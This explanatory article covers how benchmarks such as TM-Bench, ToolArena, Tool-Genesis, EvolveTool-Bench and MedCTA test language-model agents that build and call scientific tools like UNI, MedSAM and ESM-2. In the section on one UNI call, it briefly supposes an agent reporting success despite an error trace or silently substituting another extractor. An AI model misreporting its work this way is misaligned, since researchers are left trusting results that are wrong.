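# Testing whether language-model agents run scientific and medical AI tools correctly

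## What it means for an agent to run a scientific AI tool

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, carries out a task by running other software and reading its output. In science and medicine, that software is often a domain model, an AI model trained for one specialised job such as outlining an organ on a CT scan or predicting which parts of a protein touch. Benchmarks for this kind of work check whether the agent set up the domain model properly, ran it on valid data, got correct output, and told the user truthfully what happened.

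### Tool calls

On its own, a language model only produces text, so developers connect it to tools through a harness, software that also runs the tasks and records the results. A tool is a function the harness can run for the model. To use one, the model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that gives the tool's name and inputs.

The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a widely used standard for connecting AI applications to outside software, gives a simple example of a weather tool. The tool has a name, `get_weather`, a one-line description, and a schema, which is the machine-readable statement of which arguments a tool takes and of what type. Here the only required argument is `location`, a string holding a city name or zip code. The harness places all of this in the model's input. When a user asks about the weather in New York, the model emits the tool's name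 with `"location": "New York"`. The harness runs the code with that value, and the code returns a short text reporting 72°F and partly cloudy skies, with a separate field, `isError`, set to false. The harness adds the result to the conversation, and the model uses it to write its answer. An invocation is one such run of a tool, with specific argument values and input files.

Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools*, write the same loop down formally, and their notation brings out something that is easy to miss. They describe the situation at any moment as a pair (*h*, *e*), where *h* is the conversation history and *e* is the state of the environment, meaning the computer with its files and installed programs. At each step the language model reads *h* and outputs either a final result, which ends the run, or an action *a*. Running the action may change the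 environment, and it yields an observation *o*:

*a*(*e*) = (*e*′, *o*)

The harness appends *a* and *o* to *h*, and the next step begins. The model's only input is *h*. If a tool writes a file to disk, the file is in *e*, and the model cannot see its contents until an observation adds them to *h*.

### Three domain models

UNI is a feature extractor for pathology. It takes a patch, a small image cut from a scan of stained tissue, and outputs a vector of 1,024 numbers, none of which means anything to a pathologist on its own. According to MahmoodLab's *Model Card for UNI*, a simple classifier can learn to sort patches from their vectors, and another model can combine the vectors of many patches to classify a whole slide. The lab, at Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital, trained UNI on about 100 million images from about 100,000 slides. It has since released a successor, UNI2, trained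 on twice as many images.

*Segment Anything in Medical Images* (2023) presents MedSAM as a "promptable" method, meaning that the user supplies a bounding box around the object of interest. The model returns a mask, an image marking the pixels that belong to that object. In the version that Wölflein and colleagues use as a test task, the function takes the path to an abdominal CT image, four integers for the box, such as [25, 100, 155, 155], and the path where the mask should go. It saves the mask there and returns an empty dictionary, so an agent that has just run MedSAM has next to nothing in *o* and a mask in *e* that it has not looked at.

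Biologists write a protein, which is a chain of amino acids, as a string of letters. ESM-2, one of the models in Facebook AI Research's *Evolutionary Scale Modeling*, can take this string and return a contact map. For a chain of *L* amino acids, the map is an *L* × *L* table whose entry in row *i* and column *j* estimates how likely amino acids *i* and *j* are to be close together once the chain has folded. A companion model, ESMFold, predicts the full three-dimensional structure, which the user saves as a PDB file, a standard text format for atomic coordinates. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* (2026) introduces the current version, ESMFold2, which accepts DNA and small molecules alongside the protein. The test task of Wölflein and colleagues, confusingly named `esm_fold_predict`, uses ESM-2 and returns a contact map, not a folded structure.

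### Why a domain model is harder to run than a weather service

The weather service runs on someone else's computer, so the agent only has to send it a string. A domain model usually comes as a code repository and a file of weights (the numbers learned in training), and someone has to get both working on a particular machine.

Sometimes only a human can obtain a model's weights. MahmoodLab gives the weights for UNI to registered users who agree to non-commercial academic use and whose primary account email comes from their institution. It rejects requests from Gmail addresses. After approval, the user logs in with an access token, and an agent without that token cannot download the weights.

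Dependencies, the other software that a program needs, also cause trouble. For ESMFold, Facebook AI Research tells users to start from Python 3.9 or older and to install a library called OpenFold, which needs Nvidia's compiler for programs that run on graphics processors (GPUs). The installation steps for bowang-lab's *MedSAM* begin with Python 3.10 and version 2.0 of PyTorch, a neural-network library. Anyone who follows both sets of instructions ends up with two separate Python installations. Intel Labs, which distributes optimised versions of the ESM models, uses two installations for that family alone, one with Python 3.11 and PyTorch 2.4.0 and another, for ESMFold, with Python 3.7 and PyTorch 1.12.1.

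GPU memory is another limit. Facebook AI Research warns that very large models or long sequences can exhaust it, so code that works on a short protein may crash on a long one.

Unlike crashes, mistakes in preprocessing, the conversion of a file into the exact numbers that the network requires, often go unnoticed. UNI needs an image resized to 224 pixels, with each colour value *x* rescaled to (*x* − *μ*)/*σ*. For the red channel, *μ* is 0.485 and *σ* is 0.229, so a pure white pixel, whose red value is 1, becomes (1 − 0.485)/0.229, or about 2.25. If the code skips this rescaling, the network receives 1 instead of 2.25 but still outputs 1,024 numbers, with no error. Mistakes with ESM-2 can also go unnoticed. Its software puts a start marker in front of every sequence, so the first amino acid is at position 1, not 0. A programmer who overlooks this reads each amino acid's numbers from one position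 too early.

Running a model takes much less work when a developer hosts it. Biohub runs its new protein models on its own platform, where a user with an access token only has to send a sequence. Wölflein and colleagues test UNI, MedSAM and ESM-2 in forms that have to run locally.

### Wrappers, containers and a common protocol

A wrapper is the code that lets an agent call a domain model or a database as a function with named inputs and outputs. UNI's wrapper opens the image file, resizes and rescales the image, runs the network and turns the result into a plain list of numbers. A wrapper can be short. Wölflein and colleagues built ToolMaker, a system in which a language model writes wrappers from published code, and they tell the model that the new function often only needs to run the repository's existing script.

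A container packages a program with the libraries and settings it needs, so that it runs the same way on another machine and stays isolated from everything else on the host. Docker is the usual software for this, and a Docker image is the snapshot from which a container starts. ToolMaker starts with a clean Python 3.12 image and records every command that changes it, so the environment can be rebuilt. Before each trial of new code, it restores the container to its freshly installed state, because a file left over from an earlier attempt could make broken code appear to work.

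The Model Context Protocol standardises how a harness and a tool communicate. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* proposed it as a replacement for building a custom connection to each data source. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2025) note in *Code2MCP* that *N* agent applications and *M* tools may need *N* × *M* separate connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool needs to support it only once. A server offers tools, and a client inside the harness lists and calls them. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind the standard, reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits when it released the July 2026 version.

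The protocol requires every tool to have an input schema. An output schema is optional, but if a tool has one, the server must return results that conform to it. These rules cover little beyond the format of messages, so a UNI wrapper that skips the colour rescaling can still comply fully with the protocol.

### Building a wrapper and calling one

Benchmarks in this field test two jobs that are easily confused. In one, the agent receives a published repository and a task description, and has to produce a working environment and a working wrapper. TM-Bench, which Wölflein and colleagues made for ToolMaker, tests this. In the other, the wrapper already exists, as in ToolUniverse, a large collection of ready-made scientific tools, and the agent has to pick the right tool, fill in its arguments and use the result properly. Ouyang and colleagues call these the supply and the consumption of tools.

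Building a tool wrapper and calling one go wrong in different ways. When Ouyang and colleagues categorized failures in automatic repository conversion, they included environments that nobody could rebuild, misread interfaces, wrong import paths, and bugs already in the original code. Some projects depend so heavily on graphical or interactive programs that they are hard to wrap. An agent that calls a working wrapper faces none of these problems. It is more likely to make mistakes such as drawing a box around the wrong organ or using the wrong patient's file. A good score at calling tools is therefore weak evidence of skill at building them, and vice versa. If the ready-made wrapper has a bug, a benchmark that checks only the final answer will also count the resulting error as the agent's.

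Benchmark designers judge a wrapper with unit tests. A unit test is a small program that runs code and checks one property of the result, such as whether a file exists or a list has the right length. A wrapper can therefore pass several tests and still fail the one that matters to a scientist.

### One UNI call, from request to report

Suppose a researcher gives an agent an image of stained tissue and asks for its UNI features. The tool, `uni_extract_features`, takes one argument, `input_image`, the path to the file. It returns `features`, a list of decimal numbers. The call can go wrong in its setup, its input, the form or value of its output, its status, or the agent's report.

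Setup comes before the call. A missing access token stops the process with an error, which is better than a failure that goes unnoticed. MahmoodLab's sample code loads the network with the setting `pretrained=True`, and a comment beside it warns that UNI's weights will not load without that setting. If the wrapper's author leaves it out, the library builds a network of the same design with random weights, which runs without an error.

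The agent must also choose a suitable input. The schema only requires a string, so it accepts the path to any image on the disk. MahmoodLab trained UNI on patches at 20× magnification. If the agent supplies an overview picture of the entire slide instead, the wrapper shrinks it like any other image, and the resulting vector looks no different from a good one.

The output's format is the easiest thing to check. The network produces an array of shape [1, 1024], but the tool should return a flat list of 1,024 numbers. If the wrapper keeps the outer dimension, it returns a list with one element, which a unit test of the list's length will catch.

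A correctly formatted output can still contain the wrong values. Running UNI with random weights or without rescaling still produces 1,024 decimal numbers in the right arrangement. Nobody can spot the error by looking at the vector, so finding it requires comparing the vector with one from a correct run on the same image.

The tool run also returns a status showing whether it succeeded or failed. The Model Context Protocol has two kinds of failure signal. A protocol error means that the request was bad, for example because it named an unknown tool. A tool execution error arrives as an ordinary result with `isError` set to true, and clients should pass it to the language model, which can then correct its arguments and try again. These signals depend on how the wrapper handles errors. If the wrapper catches every exception and returns an empty list without flagging the error, an image that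 fails to open produces an empty list with `isError` set to false.

Finally, the language model uses *h* to write the agent's report, which is what the researcher reads. Nothing ensures that the report agrees with *h*. The agent may report that the features are ready even though the history contains an error trace, or it may have switched to a different extractor after UNI's download failed and not mentioned it. Even an honest report can be wrong, because *h* may hold only part of the result. When ToolMaker has a language model judge whether a trial run succeeded, it cuts the printed result to 10,000 characters. A UNI vector printed at full precision is roughly twice as long, so the model judges the run from about half of the numbers.

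## Tests for tools that agents build from published code

A wrapper can go wrong at any stage from installation to output, so a fair test of an agent that builds wrappers must start from an uninstalled repository and end with the output. TM-Bench, which Wölflein and colleagues released in 2025, does this and runs the finished wrapper on inputs the agent has never seen. Older coding benchmarks are narrower; SWE-bench, for instance, has agents fix problems reported on GitHub, but with the dependencies already installed.

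### What a TM-Bench task contains

TM-Bench has 15 tasks. Six come from pathology, two from radiology and two from genomics and protein research. The other five include a feature extractor for retinal photographs and a method that works out camera positions from a set of photos.

Every task definition has the same four parts. For UNI, they are a one-sentence description ("Perform feature extraction on an input image using UNI"), the address of the repository, the argument `input_image` with one example value, and a note on what the function should return. The example value is the path to a real tissue image, which the agent can use for trial runs. The definition leaves out the vector that UNI should produce for that image, so the agent can check whether its code crashes but can't compare its output with the correct answer.

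Other tasks require the agent to work out more for itself. One uses STAMP, a software pipeline for pathology slides, to train a classifier that predicts a chosen biomarker. The function receives a folder of whole-slide images, two tables, the name of the column to predict and a path for the finished model. The description doesn't mention that STAMP has to extract features from the slides before it can train anything. The agent has to learn this from the repository or from its own failed attempts.

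For grading, Wölflein and colleagues wrote 42 held-out invocations, two or three per task, that the agent never sees while building the tool. Their argument values and files differ from those in the example invocation. Two of UNI's three held-out invocations supply a breast-cancer patch, one as a JPEG and the other as a PNG. The example image is a TIFF, so a wrapper that can open only TIFF files would work during development but fail on these two invocations.

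The 124 unit tests check the results of these invocations. Each test contains one or more assertions, which are lines of code that check a condition. There are four kinds. Structure assertions check types and dimensions, such as whether UNI's features form a flat list of the right length. Value assertions check the range, accuracy or some statistical property of the output's content. File assertions check that a file exists and has the right format and content. For example, in the task for Cytopus, a database of gene sets sorted by cell type, the tool has to write a JSON file, and one test checks that the file contains all the expected keys. Execution assertions check that the run ended without an error.

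Similar tools don't always get equally thorough tests. UNI and MUSK are both pathology feature extractors. Each UNI invocation has three tests, which check the run's status, the shape and type of the features, and the feature values. MUSK has no test of the values, so a MUSK wrapper that returned incorrect features would pass if their shape and type were correct.

A tool counts as correct only if it passes every test on every held-out invocation. Partial credit would mislead, as one result shows. OpenHands, which Wölflein and colleagues compared with ToolMaker, built a STAMP feature extractor that ended in an error and failed the check that its output files exist. It still passed 3 of its 12 tests. Those three check the shape of the output files, and presumably passed because they loop over the files and there were none.

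TM-Bench includes only repositories that Wölflein and colleagues managed to install and use themselves, each fixed at an exact version, so every task is possible. An agent's score therefore probably overstates how well it would do on scientific repositories picked at random, some of which nobody can install.

### How ToolMaker builds a tool

ToolMaker follows a fixed sequence of steps and uses a language model in each. It mostly used OpenAI's GPT-4o, but used o1-mini for planning and for writing the first version of the code.

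1. An agent clones the repository, reads its instructions, installs the dependencies and downloads any pretrained weights. Its prompt describes the eventual task but tells it not to start on that task yet.
2. ToolMaker takes a snapshot of the container.
3. A second agent explores the installed repository and reads the files that matter for the task. It starts with a fresh conversation history, because the long installation log would only clutter the model's input.
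4. The model writes a plan, a numbered outline in rough pseudo-code.
5. The model turns the plan into a single Python function.
6. ToolMaker restores the snapshot and runs the function on the example invocation.
7. The model judges the result. It checks whether the returned value is plausible for the task and whether the printed output contains signs of an error. If it is satisfied, ToolMaker hands over the environment and the code, and the process ends.
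8. If not, an agent looks for the cause. It works in the container as the failed run left it, so it can open half-written files and other traces.
9. The model rewrites the function and summarises the problem in one paragraph. ToolMaker then goes back to step 6.

The summaries keep the conversation short. Let *h̄* be the history up to the plan, *σ* the summaries of all failed attempts and *m* the current code. At the start of each new attempt, ToolMaker sets the history to

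*h* = *h̄* ⊕ *σ* ⊕ *m*

where ⊕ means "followed by". The model therefore knows what went wrong before and how it tried to fix it, without having to reread every error message.

Step 7 is the weak point because the model that judges the output has no correct answer either. It can detect a crash or an empty list, but it is unlikely to detect that a plausible vector came from a network with random weights. *Paper2Agent* (2025), a later system that turns a research paper and its code into an agent, has a stricter check. It runs each tool on example data, compares the output with the results and figures that the original code reports, and then locks the tool. This catches wrong values, but only for papers whose example data and results are both available.

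### ToolMaker and OpenHands compared

Wölflein and colleagues knew of no other system designed to build tools from published code, so they adapted OpenHands, a general software-engineering agent that then had the best results on SWE-bench. They gave it much of ToolMaker's prompt text and told it to test its work. OpenHands had to produce a Python function and an installation script. The benchmark ran the script in a fresh container.

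| System and model | Correct tools (of 15) | Passed tests (of 124) | Average cost per tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ToolMaker, GPT-4o | 12 | 116 | $0.94 |
| ToolMaker, GPT-4o with paper summaries | 11 | 113 | $0.71 |
| ToolMaker, o3-mini | 9 | 107 | $0.55 |
| OpenHands, GPT-4o | 3 | 31 | $0.15 |
| OpenHands, GPT-4o with paper summaries | 3 | 31 | $0.12 |
| OpenHands, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 19 | $0.13 |
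| OpenHands, o3-mini | 1 | 15 | $0.04 |

In the main comparison, ToolMaker built correct tools for 12 of the 15 tasks and OpenHands for 3. Most of the gap comes from installation. OpenHands's installation script crashed on seven tasks, so its function never ran. Those seven tasks account for 63 of the 93 tests that OpenHands failed.

Part of the difference probably comes from how the two systems produced their installation scripts. ToolMaker records the commands that its agent runs and strings them together, while OpenHands had to write a separate script. ToolMaker also had o1-mini for planning and coding, whereas OpenHands had only GPT-4o, but the model is unlikely to be the main factor because ToolMaker still led by 9 tools to 1 when o3-mini replaced GPT-4o in both systems. OpenHands also took fewer actions per tool (7.5 on average, against 21.8 for ToolMaker), and the three tools it got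 right were among the cheapest for ToolMaker to build. None of the ablations (repeat runs with one component changed) removed the snapshots or the self-correction loop, so it is unclear how much each of these contributed.

ToolMaker failed eight tests across three tasks. Two failed because of wrong p-values from PathFinder, a method for finding biomarkers in tissue images, and two used a protein sequence with a masked position, which the ESM-2 example had not included. The other four were the full set of tests for nnU-Net, a method for training segmentation networks on medical scans, and OpenHands failed them too.

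The nnU-Net task is to train a network from scratch and save it. The example invocation uses a heart dataset, and the two held-out invocations use prostate and spleen datasets. For each dataset, the tests check only that the run finished without an error and that a trained model exists, not how well the model performs. ToolMaker made nine rounds of corrections and spent $2.90, more than on any other tool. With o3-mini it made 30 rounds for $2.74. With paper summaries it recorded no corrections and spent $0.32. It failed all four tests every time, so the extra rounds of self-correction did not fix the problem.

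Another ablation tested giving the builder a summary of each research paper, which GPT-4o wrote from the full text with the task in mind. The summaries saved work. For example, ToolMaker needed 15 actions instead of 33 for the STAMP classifier. They did not lead to more correct tools, and ToolMaker now failed on MUSK because the output had the wrong shape or type. OpenHands got the same score with and without summaries, but on different tools. With summaries, it succeeded on UNI and failed on CONCH, another pathology feature extractor, because the installation script for CONCH crashed. Across its four configurations, OpenHands solved five different tasks at least once, though never more than three in one configuration. With 15 tasks and one reported run per configuration, a difference of one or two tools may be chance.

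All of these runs used models from 2024 and early 2025, so current agents would very likely score higher.

### Installation in later systems

In *ToolRosella*, Di, Yuan and colleagues (2026) present a system that converts a repository into a set of tools that follow the Model Context Protocol. They tested it on 122 scientific repositories that they chose themselves. They counted a conversion as successful if it produced at least three tools that an agent could call and that returned valid output. TM-Bench instead specifies one tool in advance and tests it on hidden inputs, so the percentages are not comparable.

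ToolRosella converted 33.6% of the repositories on its first pass and 61.5% after three rounds of repair. GPT-5.3-Codex, which had to write everything in one go, converted 8.2%. Human engineers using the same model as an assistant converted 90.2%, but they took 31.6 minutes per repository, while ToolRosella took about 7. The 8.2% is weak evidence of what the model could do if it were allowed to run and fix its code. The engineers' result is better evidence that most of these repositories could be converted.

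Of the 81 repositories that failed on the first pass, 61 failed because of dependencies or the environment, and a missing Python module was the most common error. Problems of this kind also stopped OpenHands on almost half of TM-Bench. The repair rounds fixed 34 of the 81.

*Deploy-Master* (2026) reports a much higher success rate for installation alone. Within a day, its automated system tried 52,550 times to build an environment for a scientific tool and succeeded 50,112 times, or about 95%. But a working environment is only the first half of a TM-Bench task. The STAMP feature extractor that OpenHands built completed its installation script but failed 9 of 12 tests.

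### ToolArena and its reference implementations

KatherLab has since replaced TM-Bench with a new benchmark, ToolArena. According to the lab's *ToolMaker* (2025), ToolArena contains "significantly more tools" than TM-Bench and now holds the task definitions that ToolMaker uses.

The most useful addition in KatherLab's *ToolArena* is a working, human-written reference implementation for every task. Each task has its own folder. One file defines the task, including its inputs, outputs, example invocation and test invocations, and another contains the unit tests. The reference implementation consists of an installation script and a Python function, the same two files that an agent must deliver. If a task needs large images or datasets, another script downloads them from public sources.

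To grade an agent, a user points ToolArena to the agent's two files. ToolArena runs them in a container on the test invocations, and unit tests check the results. If the user doesn't specify these files, ToolArena runs the human solution instead, so anyone can check that a task is still solvable before blaming an agent for failing it. Tasks built on published code can become unsolvable when repositories disappear or authors rename branches. Wölflein and colleagues list both as threats to TM-Bench, even with its fixed versions. If the human solution fails the tests, the likely cause is a broken link, a changed dependency or a faulty test.

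KatherLab describes the tasks as "implementation-agnostic", so an agent's code can pass without imitating the reference, as long as it has the right function signature. To run some of the tasks, users need a token from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and approved access to several models there. One task, on answering medical questions, also requires a paid OpenAI account.

### Negative tests

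A tool passes a TM-Bench test by processing the input it is given. One of the held-out invocations for MedSAM, which should segment CT scans, is named `cucumber`. If the file shows a cucumber, as the name suggests, a wrapper that refused to process it as an abdominal scan would fail.

A negative test gives the tool invalid input, and the tool passes only if it rejects it. For UNI, the input could be the path to a text file, which should produce an error. For MedSAM, it could be a bounding box that lies outside the image, and for ESM-2, a protein sequence with a digit in it. A boundary test instead uses valid input at the edge of what the tool accepts, such as a protein of one amino acid.

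Negative tests catch a fault that ordinary tests miss. For example, the UNI wrapper that turns every exception into an empty list works correctly on valid images, so it passes all nine of UNI's tests in TM-Bench. A single negative test with a corrupt image would expose the fault.

### Tool-Genesis and interfaces that the agent must infer

Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Genesis*, set out to include negative tests. They also give the agent less guidance than TM-Bench, which specifies each tool's name, arguments and output. The agent in Tool-Genesis receives only a description of what users need, and must decide which tools to offer and what arguments each should take. For example, one reference server has a tool for searching Airbnb listings that requires a location and accepts optional dates, guest numbers and price limits. An agent building a comparable server would have to devise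 the tool and its arguments itself.

Xia and colleagues write the job as two predictions, where *x* is the description, *s* the schema and *e* the working code:

*P*(*s*, *e* | *x*) = *P*(*s* | *x*) · *P*(*e* | *s*)

The agent first predicts a schema from the description, then writes code to fit it. If the schema is wrong, the code will have the wrong interface and be of little use, even if it is otherwise well written.

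The benchmark contains 86 servers with 508 tools, 2,150 tasks and 9,441 unit tests. The tools are for everyday uses such as calendars, weather and file management. Xia and colleagues collected public servers in August and September 2025 and dropped those that would not start, duplicated others or needed outside credentials. The credentials rule would have excluded UNI, whose weights require an approved account. A language model then wrote tasks for the remaining servers, and an agent carried them out. Many of the unit tests are recordings of these runs, with the server's actual output as the expected answer. If a reference server had a bug, an agent would pass the test by reproducing it, though three graduate-level reviewers did check the tests by hand.

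Scoring has four levels. The first checks that the server lists its tools in a valid format and that it starts and responds.

The second compares the agent's schema with the reference schema. A program pairs up tools with similar names and arguments and counts the pairs whose similarity exceeds a set threshold. Suppose the agent offers four tools, the reference has six, and three pairs match. Precision is 3/4, recall is 3/6, and the score, called Schema-F1, is 2 × 0.75 × 0.5 / (0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6.

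The third level runs the unit tests, which are not pass-or-fail. For each one, the score is

UT = ½ · struct + ½ · emb

Here, "struct" measures how far the field names in the two outputs overlap, and "emb" is the similarity of the two outputs as texts, as measured by a small language model. This grades numbers generously. If the expected output gives a temperature of 72 and the tool returns 27 under the same field name, "struct" is 1. If the text similarity is 0.9, the wrong answer scores 0.95.

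At the fourth level, a fixed agent based on Qwen3-14B, a small open model, tries to solve tasks with the generated tools and again with the reference tools. Another language model grades both attempts from 0 to 1, and the benchmark combines the grades into a task score. The formula, as printed, is (1 − *g*ref) / (1 − *g*gen), with a tiny constant added to the denominator. The score is 0 even when both sets of tools earn a perfect grade, which makes this level harder to interpret than the first three.

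Each model worked in two modes. In the first, it wrote the schema and the code in a single pass. In the second, it had up to ten steps to run and repair its code. The table gives the results for two of the models.

| Model and mode | Server starts | Schema-F1 | Standard tests | With boundary and negative tests | Task score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1, single pass | 0.759 | 0.688 | 0.281 | 0.161 | 0.372 |
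| GPT-5.1, with repair | 0.941 | 0.867 | 0.421 | 0.246 | 0.604 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, single pass | 0.140 | 0.116 | 0.084 | 0.037 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with repair | 0.977 | 0.912 | 0.448 | 0.255 | 0.581 |

These numbers come from the main results table. Some numbers in the running text differ. For Gemini 3 Flash, for example, the table has 0.255 but the text has 0.726.

The servers written by Gemini 3 Flash rarely started unless the model could run and repair its code. This fits the experience with ToolMaker and ToolRosella. Once the servers ran, their interfaces were mostly right, but their unit test scores stayed below one half. The tests themselves may be partly responsible, because a newly written server is unlikely to reproduce a search result that another server returned months earlier.

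Scores fall further when boundary and negative tests are included, from 0.421 to 0.246 for GPT-5.1 with repair. Given the study's design, this drop is weak evidence that the tools accept bad input. An automatic filter removed tests with invalid inputs or type errors, and many negative tests are of that kind. Reviewers later checked that each set of tests included negative and boundary cases, but the published total of 9,441 does not count them separately. Because the scoring measures similarity, a tool that correctly rejects bad input can lose points if its error message is unusual.

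### EvolveTool-Bench and growing tool libraries

ToolMaker builds each tool from a clean start. Some agents instead keep the tools they write and add to the collection, so a later tool may duplicate an earlier one or break something that used to work. *EvolveTool-Bench* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) tests for these problems with nine sessions of 11 tasks each.

In each session, three tasks need only the tools that the agent has at the start. Two require a new tool, and two are variations that a good agent would solve by reusing a tool it already has. One task requires several tools in combination. Two contain adversarial inputs, such as odd edge cases, chosen to make a tool fail. The last is a regression check, which tests whether something that worked earlier in the session still works after the agent has added new tools. Many tasks use file formats that Kaliyev and Maryanskyy invented,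 so a model cannot rely on code from its training data.

They score each new tool by averaging four measures: the share of hidden unit tests it passes, how well it handles adversarial inputs, whether it produces valid output on held-out inputs, and the quality of its code. The right response to an adversarial input may be a refusal or a correct answer, depending on the input.

A second score, library health, describes the whole collection:

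LH = (1/6) · (*r* + (1 − *d*) + *q* + *u* + *c* + (1 − *f*))

In this formula, *r* is the rate of reuse, *d* the share of tool pairs that duplicate each other, *q* the share of tools with a quality score of at least 0.5, *u* the share of tools that the agent uses, *c* the success rate on tasks that combine tools, and *f* the failure rate on regression checks.

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy compared four systems, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the main model. One had only its starting tools. Another, called One-Shot, wrote new tools without testing them. EvoSkill wrote textual advice for itself instead of code. ARISE wrote tools, tested them in a sandbox and kept those that passed. All four completed between 63.6% and 68.2% of the tasks. Library health varied more, from 38.3% for One-Shot to 51.7% for ARISE, even though ARISE completed the fewest tasks.

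One-Shot's library was slightly less healthy than that of the system that wrote no tools (41.4%). Kaliyev and Maryanskyy take this as a sign that untested code is worse than none, but the evidence is weak because One-Shot wrote only three tools.

ARISE kept 22 tools with Claude Sonnet 4 and 13 with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. All of them had passed tests that ARISE wrote itself, but their average quality score was only about 0.35 out of 1, and correctness on the hidden tests was the weakest part. ToolMaker has a similar problem when it approves its own output. An agent that misunderstands a file format will probably write tests with the same misunderstanding.

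Kaliyev developed ARISE, so the comparison is not independent, and the paper includes no tests of statistical significance. The regression results in particular are based on very little data. Each system had only nine checks, one per session, so a single failure raises *f* by 11 percentage points.

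## Whether the tool is given valid inputs

A correctly built tool still produces a useless result if it runs on the wrong data. For an input to be valid, the harness must be able to parse the call, and the arguments must have the names and types that the schema requires. The arguments must also identify the file, region or molecule that the user is asking about. Finally, the data must be prepared as the domain model requires, for example at the right size and scale.

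Suppose a user wants MedSAM to outline the left kidney. If the agent enters the text "left kidney" instead of a bounding box, the form is wrong, and the harness can reject the call immediately. If the agent draws the box around the spleen, the target is wrong. If it draws the right box on a copy of the image that has a different size, the preparation is wrong. The call still runs in the last two cases.

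A program can check an input's form from the schema alone, but checking its target requires knowing what the user wanted, and checking its preparation requires knowing the model. Without these last two checks, many invalid inputs can go unnoticed. TM-Bench's cucumber seems to be used again in one of the held-out invocations for RETFound, the feature extractor for retinal photographs. ToolMaker's wrapper passed that invocation because Wölflein and colleagues test only whether RETFound runs without errors and returns a vector of the right shape.

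### Inputs that fit the schema and spoil the output

UNI was trained on images at 20× magnification, where a pixel usually covers about half a micrometre. At that scale, a cell nucleus 8 micrometres wide is about 16 pixels across. If an agent gives UNI a 5× image instead, the same nucleus is about 4 pixels across, and most of the detail inside it is lost.

Voxel size and orientation can also cause errors with three-dimensional scans, even when the array has the correct type and dimensions. A voxel is the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel, and its size differs from scan to scan. A mask of 1,000 voxels represents a volume of 1 millilitre if each voxel measures 1 × 1 × 1 mm, but 3.2 millilitres if each measures 0.8 × 0.8 × 5 mm. Orientation matters because the two most common file formats for medical scans, DICOM and NIfTI, number the left-right axis in opposite directions. Code that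 ignores this can give the model a mirror image, in which the left kidney appears on the right.

In *Simple Agents Outperform Experts in Biomedical Imaging Workflow Optimization*, Wang, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite the code around three imaging tools, so they had to specify what input each tool takes. Cellpose, which outlines cells in microscope images, takes three channels with pixel values between 0 and 1. In the data they prepared for it, the first channel shows the nuclei, the second shows the rest of the cell, and the third is empty. Swapping the first two channels doesn't change an image's shape or range of values, so a schema check can't detect the error.

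MedSAM's network takes images of 1024 × 1024 pixels, so images of other sizes have to be resized first, which makes bounding boxes easy to get wrong. Suppose a CT slice measures 512 × 512 pixels and the box is TM-Bench's example, [25, 100, 155, 155], where the numbers give the left, top, right and bottom edges. Resizing the slice doubles every distance, so the box has to become [50, 200, 310, 310]. If the wrapper resizes the image but not the box, the box covers rows 100 to 155, while the organ now lies in rows 200 to 310. MedSAM will still segment something, and the tool will save a correctly formatted mask of the wrong part of the body.

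TM-Bench defines this argument as a "list of 4 integers". The definition doesn't specify which image the coordinates refer to, or whether the last two numbers are a corner or a width and height. If they are a width and height, the example box would measure 155 × 155 pixels instead of 130 × 55, more than three times the area. A sentence in the tool's description would settle both questions. Better still, the wrapper could do the preparation itself, so that the agent only has to supply a file and a box measured on that file. Whoever built the wrapper would then be responsible for mistakes in preparation, and the agent would be responsible only for choosing the target.

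### The masked protein in TM-Bench

A tool's builder can prepare only for the inputs it anticipates. ToolMaker's one partial success on TM-Bench's protein task resulted from a valid but unexpected input.

The example sequence is an ordinary chain of 65 amino acids. ESM-2 also accepts a mask token, a marker that hides the amino acid at one position. Two of the three held-out invocations contain ordinary proteins. The third contains one of those proteins with a mask token in it, so the masked and unmasked versions can be compared with nothing else in the sequence changed.

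Each invocation has five tests, which check that the run finished, that the contact map and the sequence representation (the numbers ESM-2 computes for the protein) have the right types, and that both have the right values. ToolMaker's wrapper passed all five for each ordinary protein. For the masked protein, it passed the status and type tests but failed both value tests, so a user would have received an incorrect contact map that looked fine.

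When Wölflein and colleagues added a mask token to the example invocation and reran ToolMaker, the new wrapper passed every test. They conclude that the example needs to be representative of the task. One rerun isn't much evidence by itself, but ToolMaker had scored 13 out of 15 on this task in all three of its configurations, so luck is an unlikely explanation. ToolMaker seems to have lacked information rather than the skill to use it. The rerun helps explain the earlier failures, but it doesn't count as a better score because the new example reveals the feature that the held-out invocation was meant to test.

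Such a fault could arise from the mask token, which is six characters of text but one position to ESM-2. If a chain of 65 amino acids has one masked, the Python string is 70 characters long, while ESM-2 returns numbers for 67 positions: the 65 amino acids plus a start marker and an end marker. Code that skips the start marker and then takes as many positions as the string has characters works on any unmasked protein. On the masked one, it also takes the end marker, and Python raises no error. This bug would produce the same pattern of passes and failures as ToolMaker's wrapper, though the wrapper's actual bug may be different.

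A stricter wrapper, one that accepted only the letters for amino acids, would have failed this invocation too, but with an error message.

### MedCTA's tasks and tools

TM-Bench supplies the inputs, so it can't test whether an agent would choose the right ones. *MedCTA* (Ashraf, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tests this with tools that already work. It has 107 tasks built on CT scans, X-rays, pathology images, figures and reports. Each task has a reference trajectory, an expert-checked sequence of tool calls that leads to the answer.

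MedCTA has five tools. `OCR` reads the text in an image, `ImageDescription` describes the whole image, and `RegionAttributeDescription` describes the contents of a bounding box. `GoogleSearch` returns saved search results so that all models have access to the same ones, and `Calculator` does arithmetic. None is a specialised model like UNI or MedSAM, though Ashraf and colleagues list segmentation as a future addition. MedCTA therefore provides more evidence about calling tools in a medical setting than about running scientific models.

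The tasks began as simple questions from existing collections of medical images. A multimodal model rewrote them to require several steps, human annotators removed hints about which tools to use, and clinicians checked the questions, trajectories and answers. In one draft, the agent had to locate two veins in the abdomen, look for a clot in each and then name the type. The final question is only which type of venous thrombosis the CT image shows. The reference trajectory is to describe the image, then examine the region where the clot lies. The average trajectory has 3.1 steps, and the benchmark took 321 hours of human work.

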